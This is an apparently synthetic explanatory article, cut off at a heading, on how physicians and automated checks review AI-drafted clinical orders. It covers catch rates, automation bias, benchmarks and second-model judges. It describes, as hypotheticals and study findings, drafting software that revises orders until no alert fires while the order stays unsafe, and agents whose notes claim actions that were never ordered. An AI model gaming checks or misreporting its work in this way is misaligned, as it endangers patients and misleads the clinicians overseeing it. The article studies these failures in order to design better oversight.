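# Human Oversight of AI-Proposed Clinical Plans: Automated Checks, Physician Sign-Off and the Evidence on Caught Errors

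## How an AI-proposed plan becomes an order, and what each check has to catch

In human oversight of AI-proposed clinical plans, software drafts a medical decision and a clinician keeps the authority to put it into effect. The draft may be a diagnosis, a laboratory or imaging order, a prescription, a follow-up appointment or a reply to a patient's message. Until a clinician approves it, the draft is only a proposed plan, so no pharmacy receives it and no nurse acts on it. The plan usually goes through two checks before it reaches the patient. Software tests it against the medical record, and a clinician reads and signs it.

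For decades, record systems have checked the prescriptions that doctors type in against the patient's list of allergies. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text from text, have partly reversed these roles, since the software now drafts the order and a person looks for mistakes. Research on medical AI agents (systems that work through a task in several steps, often by calling on other software) has mostly not examined how well people do this. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of such agents and found that they relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulated settings, retrospective data and small panels of experts. Researchers had evaluated safety and the effect on clinical work less consistently.

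### From the record to the signature

For example, Oracle Health, a large supplier of electronic health records, added order drafting to its Clinical AI Agent for clinicians in the United States in February 2026 (Oracle, 2026). The software listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up visits. The physician then reviews and approves them.

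The agent first reads its inputs, which according to Oracle include the conversation, previous order activity, the patient's order history, the physician's ordering "favorites" and the organisation's preferences. In August Oracle (2026) announced a further function that gathers medical history, laboratory results and medications from across the record. Several of these inputs reflect ordering habits, and a draft built on what a physician usually orders will probably look right to that physician. This speeds approval but may also make it harder to notice that the patient is an exception. Any entry the software reads may also be wrong or out of date. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, warns of agents that act on data synchronised minutes or hours earlier, after the patient's condition has changed.

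The Oracle software then drafts an order for review. When a clinician mentions a medicine aloud, it infers the likely dose, frequency and preferred pharmacy, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). The clinician may have said only the drug's name. *CAREAgent* (2026), which presents a research system for generating orders, lists more fully what a medication order contains: name, dosage, route, frequency, duration in days, rationale and priority. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right, so a physician who recognises the drug may still miss a wrong dose.

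The draft must then pass the validation gates, which are automated checks, before it reaches the clinician or takes effect. A rule-based check applies fixed rules to structured data, for example an allergy match or a dose limit. In a model-based check, a second AI model reads the plan and the record and judges the plan. A gate that finds a problem can impose a hard stop, which blocks the plan, or show a soft alert, which the clinician can dismiss. Oracle mentions no automated safety check in its February announcement, though a hospital's record system may run its own checks on every order, whether a person or an AI drafted it. Oracle's record software treats a draft as a distinct stage. *Medications and Orders 26.04.01*, a set of Oracle release notes, describes a page that gives financial information about a draft prescription, including its cost, any alternatives and whether the insurer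 requires prior authorization.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes a more layered design. Before the agent plans anything, one gate checks whether the request is within the agent's scope and how it handles private health information. Another checks whether the agent's reasoning is plausible and whether any values are out of bounds. The system then sorts proposed actions by risk and sends the high-risk ones to a human reviewer with the agent's full reasoning. If a later scan of the audit log finds an anomaly, the system pauses and alerts a supervisor.

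The clinician can approve the plan, change it or reject it. Systems vary considerably in how much information they provide for this decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, a research agent that chooses only from a predefined set of options and records the evidence available at each stage, along with the probability assigned to each option. A reviewer can use this record to trace a missed diagnosis step by step. The evaluation was retrospective, so it is still unknown how clinicians would use the record or whether it would change their decisions.

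The physician's signature turns the draft plan into an order or message that others carry out. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes a separation between recommendation, authorization and execution, with a licensed clinician or a designated operational owner as the decision-maker of record, regardless of how a court might later interpret the signature. After the signature, the pharmacy dispenses the medicine, the laboratory runs the test or the patient receives the message. A pharmacist or nurse may still question the order, as they might any other, but a physician has already signed it.

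### Approval before action and review after it

Some systems act without a clinician's signature on each order. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades clinical AI on five levels, from A0 to A4. At A0 and A1, the software informs or advises. At A2, it prepares a ready-to-execute order, and a clinician must give explicit, informed authorization for each case before the order is released. At A3, the software acts within set bounds without case-by-case authorization. A4 covers adaptive, autonomous management. The grade applies to a task and an action within a workflow, so one product could be A2 for prescriptions and A3 for routing messages. Order drafting as Oracle describes it fits A2.

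Hospitals often distinguish "human in the loop" (a person approves each action) from "human on the loop" (a person reviews a log of actions afterwards). *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts log review only when staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve individually, and a reliable mechanism flags unusual actions before they do harm. It requires a person to approve every clinical order and every change to a medication list. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, similarly holds that oversight matters most before a high-consequence or irreversible action and least as a nominal final step.

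Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a centre affiliated with Harvard Medical School, has argued for moving the other way. In a 2025 keynote reported by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he said that case-by-case control erodes clinicians' skills, wastes time and scales badly. He also argued that an AI system improves performance less when a physician uses it than when it runs by itself. He still held that a health system has to deploy with a human in the loop first and then loosen control step by step. Much of this disagreement is about how many errors individual approval removes and how many it adds.

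*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) suggests letting agents prepare low-risk, protocol-driven packages under general supervision and adding deliberate friction at the high-risk steps. This works only if someone can tell in advance which plans are high-risk, but some dangerous orders look ordinary.

### What can go wrong in the plan and in the review

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has a urinary infection. She takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and lisinopril, which lowers blood pressure. Her record lists a penicillin allergy. Her last creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, was 1.1 mg/dL five months ago. The AI proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic for urinary infections.

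The drug is not a penicillin, so an allergy check that works correctly lets it through. But it strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. It can also raise potassium to a dangerous level when combined with lisinopril. The kidneys clear the drug, so the right dose depends on kidney function, which nobody has measured for five months.

If the draft prescribes the antibiotic as though she took no warfarin, it contains an error of commission, meaning the plan includes something wrong or harmful. If it also orders no clotting test and no fresh creatinine or potassium, it contains an error of omission, meaning the plan leaves out something necessary. Software can match a drug on the order against a drug on the medication list, but it can detect a missing blood test only if someone has written a rule requiring that test. How soon a reviewer must see the order depends on the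 drug. The interaction with warfarin typically builds over days, so a reviewer who read the log the next morning might still stop the course before she bled. If a drug does its damage with the first dose, the same review would come too late.

Omissions are common in simpler AI drafts. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which a system running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of hospital stays for 11 physicians. The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of the summaries, flagging omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented content) in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm. These figures are for summaries, not orders, and count only the faults that the physicians noticed.

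Reviewers also err in ways that the draft itself brings about. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the suggestion did not mention. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, trace the term to a study of pilots in a flight simulator. In later laboratory versions with students, the experimenters told participants that the automated aid was imperfect and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. (Researchers in that field apply "omission" and "commission" to the operator's mistakes, so a study that reports omission errors may be counting missed alarms and not tests missing from a plan.)

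Alberdi and colleagues think "complacency" is too simple an explanation for missed errors like these. They studied readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) who used software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others on other cases, and the harmful effect could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool. The researchers suggest that a reader may miss a cancer by cutting short the search of the image, perhaps because checking many false prompts has used up the time. A reader may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence of health, which the designers never intended, or demand stronger signs than usual before acting on an unmarked area. A physician who reviews the antibiotic order could make similar mistakes. If she sees a tidy draft and no alert, she may assume that someone or something has already considered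 warfarin, which she might have thought of herself if there had been no draft.

Review needs more than one measure. The catch rate is the share of erroneous plans that a check or a reviewer stops or corrects, but a reviewer can also make a harmful edit, which is a change that makes a sound plan worse. Suppose the AI had drafted a better plan for our patient, with a suitable antibiotic and a clotting test on the fourth day. If a hurried physician deleted the test as unnecessary, the physician would have introduced an error into a sound plan.

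The easiest figure for hospitals to count is the agreement rate, the share of AI proposals that reviewers approve, whether right or wrong. Approving 99 plans in 100 is excellent if only one was wrong, but alarming if ten were, because reviewers then approved at least nine wrong plans. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* similarly warns that an override rate near zero may mean the checkpoint has become a rubber stamp. A reviewer who approves a proposal in under five seconds is technically in the loop but provides little oversight. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which plans are wrong, so they often use planted errors, which are mistakes put into a plan or a piece of advice on purpose.

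### The arithmetic of layered checks

These quantities fit into one short formula. Let *e* be the share of AI plans that are in error and *g* the gate's catch rate. Let *r* be the reviewer's catch rate on the errors that the gate missed, and *d* the share of sound plans that the reviewer makes worse. Then:

**share of bad plans committed = e(1 − g)(1 − r) + (1 − e)d**

The left-hand term covers the erroneous plans that get past both the gate and the reviewer. The right-hand term adds the sound plans that review spoils. An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves: 1,000 plans, a gate that catches 60% of errors, a reviewer who catches one third of the remaining errors, and harmful edits to 0.2% of sound plans.

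| Out of 1,000 plans | e = 5% | e = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in error | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the gate catches | 30 | 3 |
| Errors that reach the reviewer | 20 | 2 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Sound plans the reviewer makes worse | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad plans committed | 15.2 | 3.3 |

At an error rate of 5%, review cuts the number of bad plans from 20 to about 15. At 0.5%, the same reviewer working to the same standard raises the number from 2 to about 3, because there are fewer errors to catch but about the same number of sound plans that an edit could make harmful.

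Review reduces the count only when the errors it catches, e(1 − g)r, outnumber the ones it creates, (1 − e)d. With these values, the two are equal when about 1.5% of AI plans are wrong. A better gate raises this break-even rate. If the gate caught 90% of errors, review would create very slightly more errors than it caught, even if 5% of plans were wrong.

The more accurate AI is still preferable, since 3 bad plans are better than 15. But this result does not show that a hospital with a good AI should abandon signatures, because the formula counts all errors as equally severe, so a deleted reminder weighs as much as a fatal bleed. If reviewers mostly catch grave errors and mostly introduce trivial ones, review could be well worth having at 0.5%. The formula also leaves out sound plans that the gate blocks by mistake, the delay this causes, and the physician's time. Judging whether review helps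 requires the rate of harmful edits as well as the catch rate, and an experiment that contains only wrong plans cannot measure the rate of harmful edits.

### Why the reviewer must be tested on what the gate missed

Multiplying the separately measured miss rates of the gate and the physician generally gives the wrong combined miss rate, because the erroneous plans that pass the gate are not a random sample of all erroneous plans. The gate tends to remove conspicuous errors, such as a penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy or a tenfold overdose, and physicians are also good at spotting these.

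Suppose the gate catches 30 of 50 erroneous plans, and a reviewer who sees all 50 catches 27 of those 30 but only 3 of the 20 that the gate missed. Then 17 errors pass both layers. A hospital that multiplied the two separate miss rates of 40% would expect only 8 (50 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for mammography. If the reader and the software search an image separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their two miss rates plus a covariance term. The covariance is positive when images that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. In the invented hospital above, the product is 16% and the true figure is 34%, so the covariance is 18 points. The covariance can also be negative, which lowers the chance that both miss, when the software does well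 on images that readers find hard.

Their numerical illustration, which uses made-up but realistic values, suggests that improving an automated check helps most in cases where people miss far more without it. On difficult images, the reader missed 90% of cancers when the software had failed to mark them and 40% when it had marked them. On easy images, the figures were 18% and 14%. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on the easy images lowered the overall miss rate in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%, although those images were nine tenths of the total. The same improvement on the difficult images lowered it to 17.1%. By analogy, another check for penicillin allergies may add little to what physicians already notice, whereas a check on the age of a creatinine result may add more.

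Strigini and colleagues also distrusted multiplication because the human may behave differently when the machine is there. A physician who knows that a plan has passed every automated check may read it less closely, so *r* falls even for errors she would ordinarily have seen. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) is more optimistic about some arrangements. It argues that when AI serves as an advisory or audit layer, its errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, so even an imperfect system adds safety. It treats uncritical deference to wrong AI output as the most dangerous case. Order drafting carries that risk because the physician starts from the AI's answer. The formula therefore needs a value of *r* measured with physicians reviewing plans that have already been through the automated checks, with whatever alerts and reassurances the real system displays.

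### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The worked example held *r* at one third while errors became ten times rarer, which was probably generous. The gate also makes bad plans rarer for the reviewer. At an error rate of 5%, about one in 49 of the plans that reach the reviewer is bad, and at 0.5%, about one in 500.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and harmless ones. The students had practised with feedback and were told before each block what share of the images would be cancerous. In both experiments, they missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When 10%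 of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average.

Adding reviewers, the obvious remedy, does not always reduce misses. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image. The group did better than individuals in most conditions but missed more targets at 10% prevalence. When each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote makes a miss even more likely. The participants were students working without an AI draft, so the 51.1% figure should not be applied to physicians and prescriptions. The direction of the effect is still relevant here, and it also appears in research on radiology and airport baggage screening.

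Long experience with a reliable machine seems to have a similar effect. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on operators who monitor automated systems, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review centred on aviation, reports that people become worse at picking out infrequent, unpredictable signals over a long watch. A physician who signs drafts at the end of a clinic is in a somewhat similar position, with the added pressure of a full inbox.

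*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that the cost of verifying output can rise as the output improves, because people disproportionately miss rare targets. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant grows with the AI's accuracy, and adds that even well-motivated supervisors have limited time. Higher volume can also outweigh a gain in accuracy. If AI triples the applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

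The loss of vigilance may level off. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are rare in screening and that the software seldom fails to mark them, so readers may never see enough failures to notice when they become even rarer. If the same holds for prescriptions, a physician's attention may drop when they first come to trust the drafts, then stay about the same.

The same rarity complicates experiments. Fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, so researchers who test mammography software include far more cancers in their trials than a clinic would see. In trials with planted errors, a physician who sees a wrong plan in every fourth case soon learns to look for errors, and she may catch a much larger share of them than she would if one plan in 500 were wrong. In the worked example, if *r* fell from one third to one sixth, the AI error rate below which review does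 more harm than good would rise from about 1.5% to about 2.9%.

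## Tests of the automated checks on allergies, drugs and laboratory values

Most automated checks in hospital ordering systems are rule-based, and each finds only the kinds of mistake its rules cover. The trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole order for the 74-year-old woman on warfarin would typically go through five such checks.

| Check | What it reads | When it alerts | Result for this order |
|---|---|---|---|
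| Allergy and cross-reactivity | Ordered drug, allergy list | The drug matches a listed allergen or a close chemical relative | Passes: not a relative of penicillin |
| Drug interaction | Ordered drug, current medications | The pair appears in an interaction table above a set severity | Alert for warfarin; also for lisinopril if the hospital displays that grade |
| Duplicate therapy | Ordered drug, current medications | Two drugs share an ingredient or a class | Passes |
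| Dose by kidney function | Dose, age, sex, weight, latest creatinine | Kidney function is too low for the dose | Passes at about 42 mL/min |
| Required laboratory values | Ordered drug, dated test results | A required result is missing, too old or out of range | Depends on the hospital's rule |

Some of these checks also flag sensible orders. If the AI had proposed cephalexin, a chemical relative of penicillin, many systems would have shown a cross-reactivity alert, although most people with a penicillin allergy on their record can take it safely. A patient who starts warfarin after a blood clot usually takes a second anticoagulant for the first few days, and a duplicate-therapy check may flag this deliberate overlap.

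The kidney check needs some arithmetic. Software often uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. With age in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL:

**clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women**

For this patient, (66 × 60) ÷ (72 × 1.1) is 50, and multiplying by 0.85 gives a creatinine clearance of about 42 mL/min. The usual minimum for a full dose of this antibiotic is 30 mL/min, so the order passes. But the creatinine result is five months old. If her creatinine has since risen to 1.6 mg/dL, her clearance is 29 mL/min and the same rule would require a lower dose.

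Only the fifth check can flag the old result. A rule that accepts creatinine results up to a year old passes the order, while a 90-day limit stops it. The shorter limit is safer for this patient, but it also interrupts orders for many people whose kidney function has not changed.

The warfarin alert is correct. The physician can respond by choosing another antibiotic, or she can keep the drug and enter a reason such as "will monitor". Entering a reason closes the alert but does not order an INR (international normalized ratio), the blood test that shows whether warfarin's effect has become too strong. None of the five checks looks for an INR order on the fourth day. A hospital could add a rule for this, but it would need a similar rule for every drug combination that requires a follow-up test.

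The checks also do not test whether the diagnosis is right, so a safe drug at the right dose would pass all five even if the patient did not have the infection. Bacteria in the urine are common in older women and usually need no antibiotic if there are no symptoms. The patient's symptoms, or the lack of them, are in the conversation or a free-text note, which a rule for structured fields does not cover.

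Hospitals must also decide which rules can block an order outright. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues sketch an unbuilt design in which software tests every action of a clinical AI agent against explicit constraints. They treat a major interaction with warfarin as a hard constraint. A clinician may deviate from softer norms, such as guideline recommendations, if she records and signs a reason.

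A hard stop on this pair would sometimes block a prescription that a doctor has good reason to write. Doctors knowingly prescribe this antibiotic to patients on warfarin when, for example, the bacteria resist the alternatives, and they then reduce the warfarin dose and test the INR more often. A hospital could bar the AI from drafting the combination but still let physicians order it by hand, so a physician would have to think of it first.

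### How alerts change orders

Testers can check these rules directly by planting errors. In a test from the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, hospital staff enter made-up orders for made-up patients and record which dangerous orders trigger a warning. The test covers the system as the hospital has configured it, which matters because hospitals with the same software may have switched on different alerts. Zheng and colleagues suggest running each version of a rule set on past patients and counting the orders it wrongly rejects and those it wrongly allows.

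Neither test shows what a physician does with a warning. For a soft alert, the gate's catch rate *g* in the earlier formula is a product:

**g = s × h**

Here *s* is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert, and *h* is the share of those alerts that lead the physician to change the order. Broader rules raise *s*, but they also trigger alerts on safe orders, and physicians who see many pointless alerts tend to dismiss the useful ones too. In this invented example, 20 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous:

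| | Narrow rules | Broad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on dangerous orders | 12 | 18 |
| Alerts on safe orders | 28 | 382 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share of right alerts that change the order | 80% | 33% |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 9.6 | 6 |

In a test with 20 planted orders, the broad rules would score better than the narrow ones, flagging 18 orders instead of 12. In use, they stop fewer dangerous orders because physicians act on only 33% of their correct alerts. That share would have to be at least 53% for the broad rules to do as well as the narrow ones.

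Zheng and colleagues cite an override rate of about 90% for alerts that are not tailored to the patient. Such a high rate can be consistent with good judgment. With the broad rules above, a physician who judged every alert correctly would still override 382 of 400, or 95.5%. Like an agreement rate, an override rate does not distinguish correct decisions from dangerous ones. Somebody has to review the individual orders to tell them apart.

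Better targeting seems to help more than removing alerts. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which intensive care units switched, in a staggered, random order, to alerts that took account of each patient's history. These alerts reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received. For the woman on warfarin, a tailored alert might show her last INR and the missing potassium result, which would give the physician something to act on.

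AI drafting software can run the checks itself and revise an order before anyone sees an alert. This would spare the physician many interruptions, but the software may keep revising until a draft triggers no alerts, even though that draft may not be safe. For example, for a patient taking warfarin, it might replace trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with ciprofloxacin, another antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect. If the hospital's interaction table grades that pair just below the alert threshold, the physician receives an order with no alert and much the same problem.

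### What AI drafts leave out

Rules of this kind mainly test what an order contains, but the best evidence on errors in AI advice suggests that the more serious problem is usually something missing. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which primary care physicians had asked specialists at Stanford Health Care for advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

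In the first version, which covered 31 models, the worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. The top models did better largely because they left out fewer important diagnostic tests.

The benchmark's design accounts for part of the 76.6%. When Wu and colleagues simulated a system that chose actions at random, omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, so the list of actions already made omissions more likely. The automated grader also often scored an action as missing when the model had implied it but not stated it. This strictness may be unfair to a model advising a doctor who can fill in the gaps, but it seems about right for drafting orders, since the laboratory will not run a test that the plan only implies.

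Rule-based checks are badly suited to catching errors of omission. In the first version, a plan that recommended only reassurance produced 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, and every model had a lower rate of cases with severe harm. Yet that plan would pass every allergy, interaction and dose check because it orders no drugs. OpenAI's o3 mini also omitted needed actions, though to a lesser degree. It was the least likely of the tested models to add actions of doubtful value, but it included all the strongly recommended actions in only 28.2% of cases. A hospital that compared models by how many alerts their orders triggered might well choose the one that recommended too little.

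In the 2026 revision of the benchmark, which covers newer models, Wu and colleagues report severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of those errors were omissions, and doing nothing led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Systems that search medical references before answering generally did better than general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reports that Ask, an assistant from the physicians' network Doximity, came first in a July round that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The test set consists of 100 original cases and 1,000 variants that add or change details in them, although Fortune describes all 1,100 as real cases. The variants show whether a model's advice holds up under irrelevant changes, but add less information about new medical problems.

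Wu and colleagues caution that their rates apply to this set of cases and don't measure how often patients would be harmed. The cases were also fairly hard, since a primary care physician had needed a specialist's help with each one. A model that drafts refills and routine blood tests might make severe errors much less often.

More recent models still miss serious illness. Cortico, which publishes its own safety benchmark of 900 synthetic patients, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of the 640 serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 14. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, missed 316. Most of Astra's misses were pancreatic cancers, of which it missed 11 of 25. A model that misses 2% of serious cases in a hospital's own tests could therefore have a far higher miss rate for one disease, and the hospital would need to test many cases of that disease to find out.

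### Actions that stay in the note

An agent can also plan the right action but fail to carry it out. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents inside a working copy of an electronic record system. Each of the 100 tasks required the agent to find information in a patient's record, reason about it, place orders and write a note. The researchers graded the orders by checking the record afterwards, so an agent received no credit for only saying that it had placed an order.

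GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%. The same two models lead the project's public leaderboard, so these scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

A task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of its checkpoints. There are 670 in total, or nearly seven per task. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete only about 46% of tasks. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. It succeeded on all three attempts in 28% of tasks and at least once in about 57%, so the result depended on the run for nearly three tasks in ten. A hospital can therefore infer little about the next plan from a single good one.

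When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at clinical reasoning, they often identified the right problem but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. Most failures at placing orders were what Liu and colleagues call an output gap, in which the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. Problems with placing orders made up between 14% and 21% of failures, a similar share in weak and strong models.

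In the warfarin example, the note might include "repeat INR on day 4" while the list of orders contains only the antibiotic. The interaction check then has no INR order to examine, and a physician who reads the note has good reason to think the test is arranged.

This error is fairly easy to catch with a purpose-built check, because the note and the orders don't match. One program could extract the promised actions from the note, and another could search for an order matching each one. Liu and colleagues grade some checkpoints in a similar way, with a language model extracting values from the text and ordinary code comparing them with the record. But the benchmark also specifies which actions the task required, and a check in a clinic would not have that information. If the agent left the INR out of both the note and the orders, the check would find no mismatch.

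Rule-based checks have one advantage when an agent's note misstates the record. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes made such errors, for example by describing a patient as not taking a stomach-acid drug when the record listed one. These errors do not affect an interaction check, because it reads the medication list directly.

### A second model as a check

A second model can catch some of what the rules miss because it can read free text. It could flag that the woman reported no urinary symptoms, or that a patient taking an antibiotic with warfarin needs an INR test that nobody ordered. It is hard to know how often it would do so, and to decide what should happen when it finds a problem.

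*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system with unusually explicit rules for this. CLEAR-Med answers questions about a research table of 532 newborns with possible brain injury. It does not write orders, but its control flow could also apply to proposed plans.

A first model, ChatGPT, turns the question into a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Ordinary code then runs checks, including whether the units and arithmetic are correct and whether the query selected the right group of infants. If the draft passes, a second model from a different company, Claude, reviews the question, query, result and draft, and must then accept, repair or abstain. For a repair, Claude sends instructions back to ChatGPT, which writes a new query, and the new draft goes through all the checks again. Claude is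 not allowed to write a replacement number itself.

CLEAR-Med allows only one repair and gives no answer after a second failure. It also gives no answer if the reviewing model is unavailable or returns a garbled decision, which engineers call failing closed. A system that failed open would release the draft anyway, and a physician might assume it had passed the usual review.

The retry limit matters because every new attempt gives a wrong draft another chance to pass review. Suppose a drafting model keeps making the same kind of mistake and the reviewer misses 10% of wrong drafts, independently each time. The chance that a wrong draft passes within *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% for two attempts and 65% for ten.

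Dehkalani and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. The software releases an answer only if it passes every coded check, and otherwise abstains. If each check is sound, meaning that an answer passes only when it has the property being checked, then every released answer has all of those properties. For a prescription, this could guarantee that the dose is within the limit for the recorded kidney function, but not that the patient needs the drug, unless someone managed to write a sound check for that.

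The experiments so far cover only the first half of the system. The researchers asked 25 questions five times each. The query-writing model was right on 83 of 125 attempts (66.4%), compared with 15 (12%) for ChatGPT without the database. This mostly shows that a model needs access to the data to answer questions about it. The researchers plan to test the reviewing model and the abstentions separately, so CLEAR-Med does not yet have a catch rate.

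Sending a rejected plan back to the drafting model for repair can also improve the plan's appearance more than its content. Suppose an automated check requires hospital discharge plans to have sections on follow-up appointments, medications, patient education and symptoms to watch for. If the check rejects a plan because one section is blank, the model will probably fill it in, and the new version will pass. The share of complete plans rises, but the check does not test whether the appointment is with the right clinic or soon enough.

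The most useful recent evidence on measured catch rates comes from patient messages. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers questions about surgery. At least two physicians assessed each exchange and considered 357 of the assistant's responses incorrect. A model-based judge assessed the same exchanges without access to the physicians' verdicts. It flagged 322 of the 357 incorrect responses, a catch rate of 90.2%, and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones.

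The judge reviewed past exchanges and did not affect what patients received. If it had been used to block responses, it would have reduced the share of incorrect responses from 27.8% to 3.8% of those that passed. But the incorrect responses included incomplete answers and cases in which the assistant had no answer, which are probably easier to recognise than a fluent, plausible answer with the wrong medication advice.

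The value of the flags also depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of 10,000 responses were wrong, the same judge would flag about 90 of the 100 errors and about 533 correct responses, so only about one flag in seven would point to a real error. If a hospital improved its assistant, a smaller share of the judge's flags would therefore be correct, and staff might begin to dismiss them as they dismiss drug alerts.

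### When both models make the same mistake

Collaco and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both the assistant and the judge. The judge had its own clinical reference material, so it did more than repeat the first answer. But if the model has learned something false about a drug, the error may affect both the answer and the check. In the terms of the mammography research described earlier, the covariance between the two miss rates is likely to be positive.

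Using a model from another company as the reviewer removes only part of this problem, because different models learn from much of the same text, including outdated guidelines and common misconceptions. The reviewer also starts from the first model's draft, so it may check the stated reasoning more closely than it checks for omissions, as a physician may when reading a tidy order.

In the 2026 revision of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues compared teams in which one model revised another's plan with teams in which a model revised its own. The mixed teams' overall score, which rewards plans for including the right actions and leaving out wrong ones, was 2.6 percentage points higher, a useful but modest gain. The quality of the final reviewer mattered more than whether the models differed, and some teams did no better than the best single model. Replacing a strong reviewer with a weaker one for variety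 could therefore make the result worse.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, scores the harm from what a model leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. Some failures are shared between models and others are not. On one scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over repeated runs while Claude Opus averaged 0, so a review by Opus might have supplied what was missing. On another, five of the six models scored 2 and the sixth scored 3. Many of the scores come from a single response, and the models were answering questions, not reviewing each other's work. But if all six models tend to leave something out of their own answers, they can't be relied on to notice when it is missing from someone else's.

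Pancreatic cancer may be another shared weakness. In Cortico's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI, each missed 11 of the 25 cases. The totals do not show whether they missed the same patients. A second opinion from the other model would have found none of the missed cancers if they did, and all of them if the two models missed entirely different patients. Hospitals that want to use one model to check another need case-by-case results for both models on the same patients.

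Benchmarks may understate omissions that models share. Wu and colleagues compiled their list of possible actions by asking eight language models for suggestions, which physicians then grouped, reviewed and rated. If none of the eight models suggested an important action, it might never have reached the list, and no model could then lose points for omitting it.

All of these checks also depend on the same source data. If warfarin is missing from the medication list, the interaction rule can't flag an antibiotic that interacts with it, and a second model that reads the same list will probably miss the interaction too.

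## Audits of the record that the checks treat as ground truth

A validation gate can check a plan only against the medical record. If the record is wrong, the gate can pass a harmful order or block a good one even when every rule works as intended. Checking whether the record matches the patient requires information from outside it, such as an interview about the pills the patient takes, an allergy test or a new blood sample.

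Tests with planted errors don't cover medication lists that differ from what patients actually take. For a Leapfrog test, hospital staff enter a made-up patient whose list is correct by definition, so the resulting catch rate is a best case.

### Medication lists

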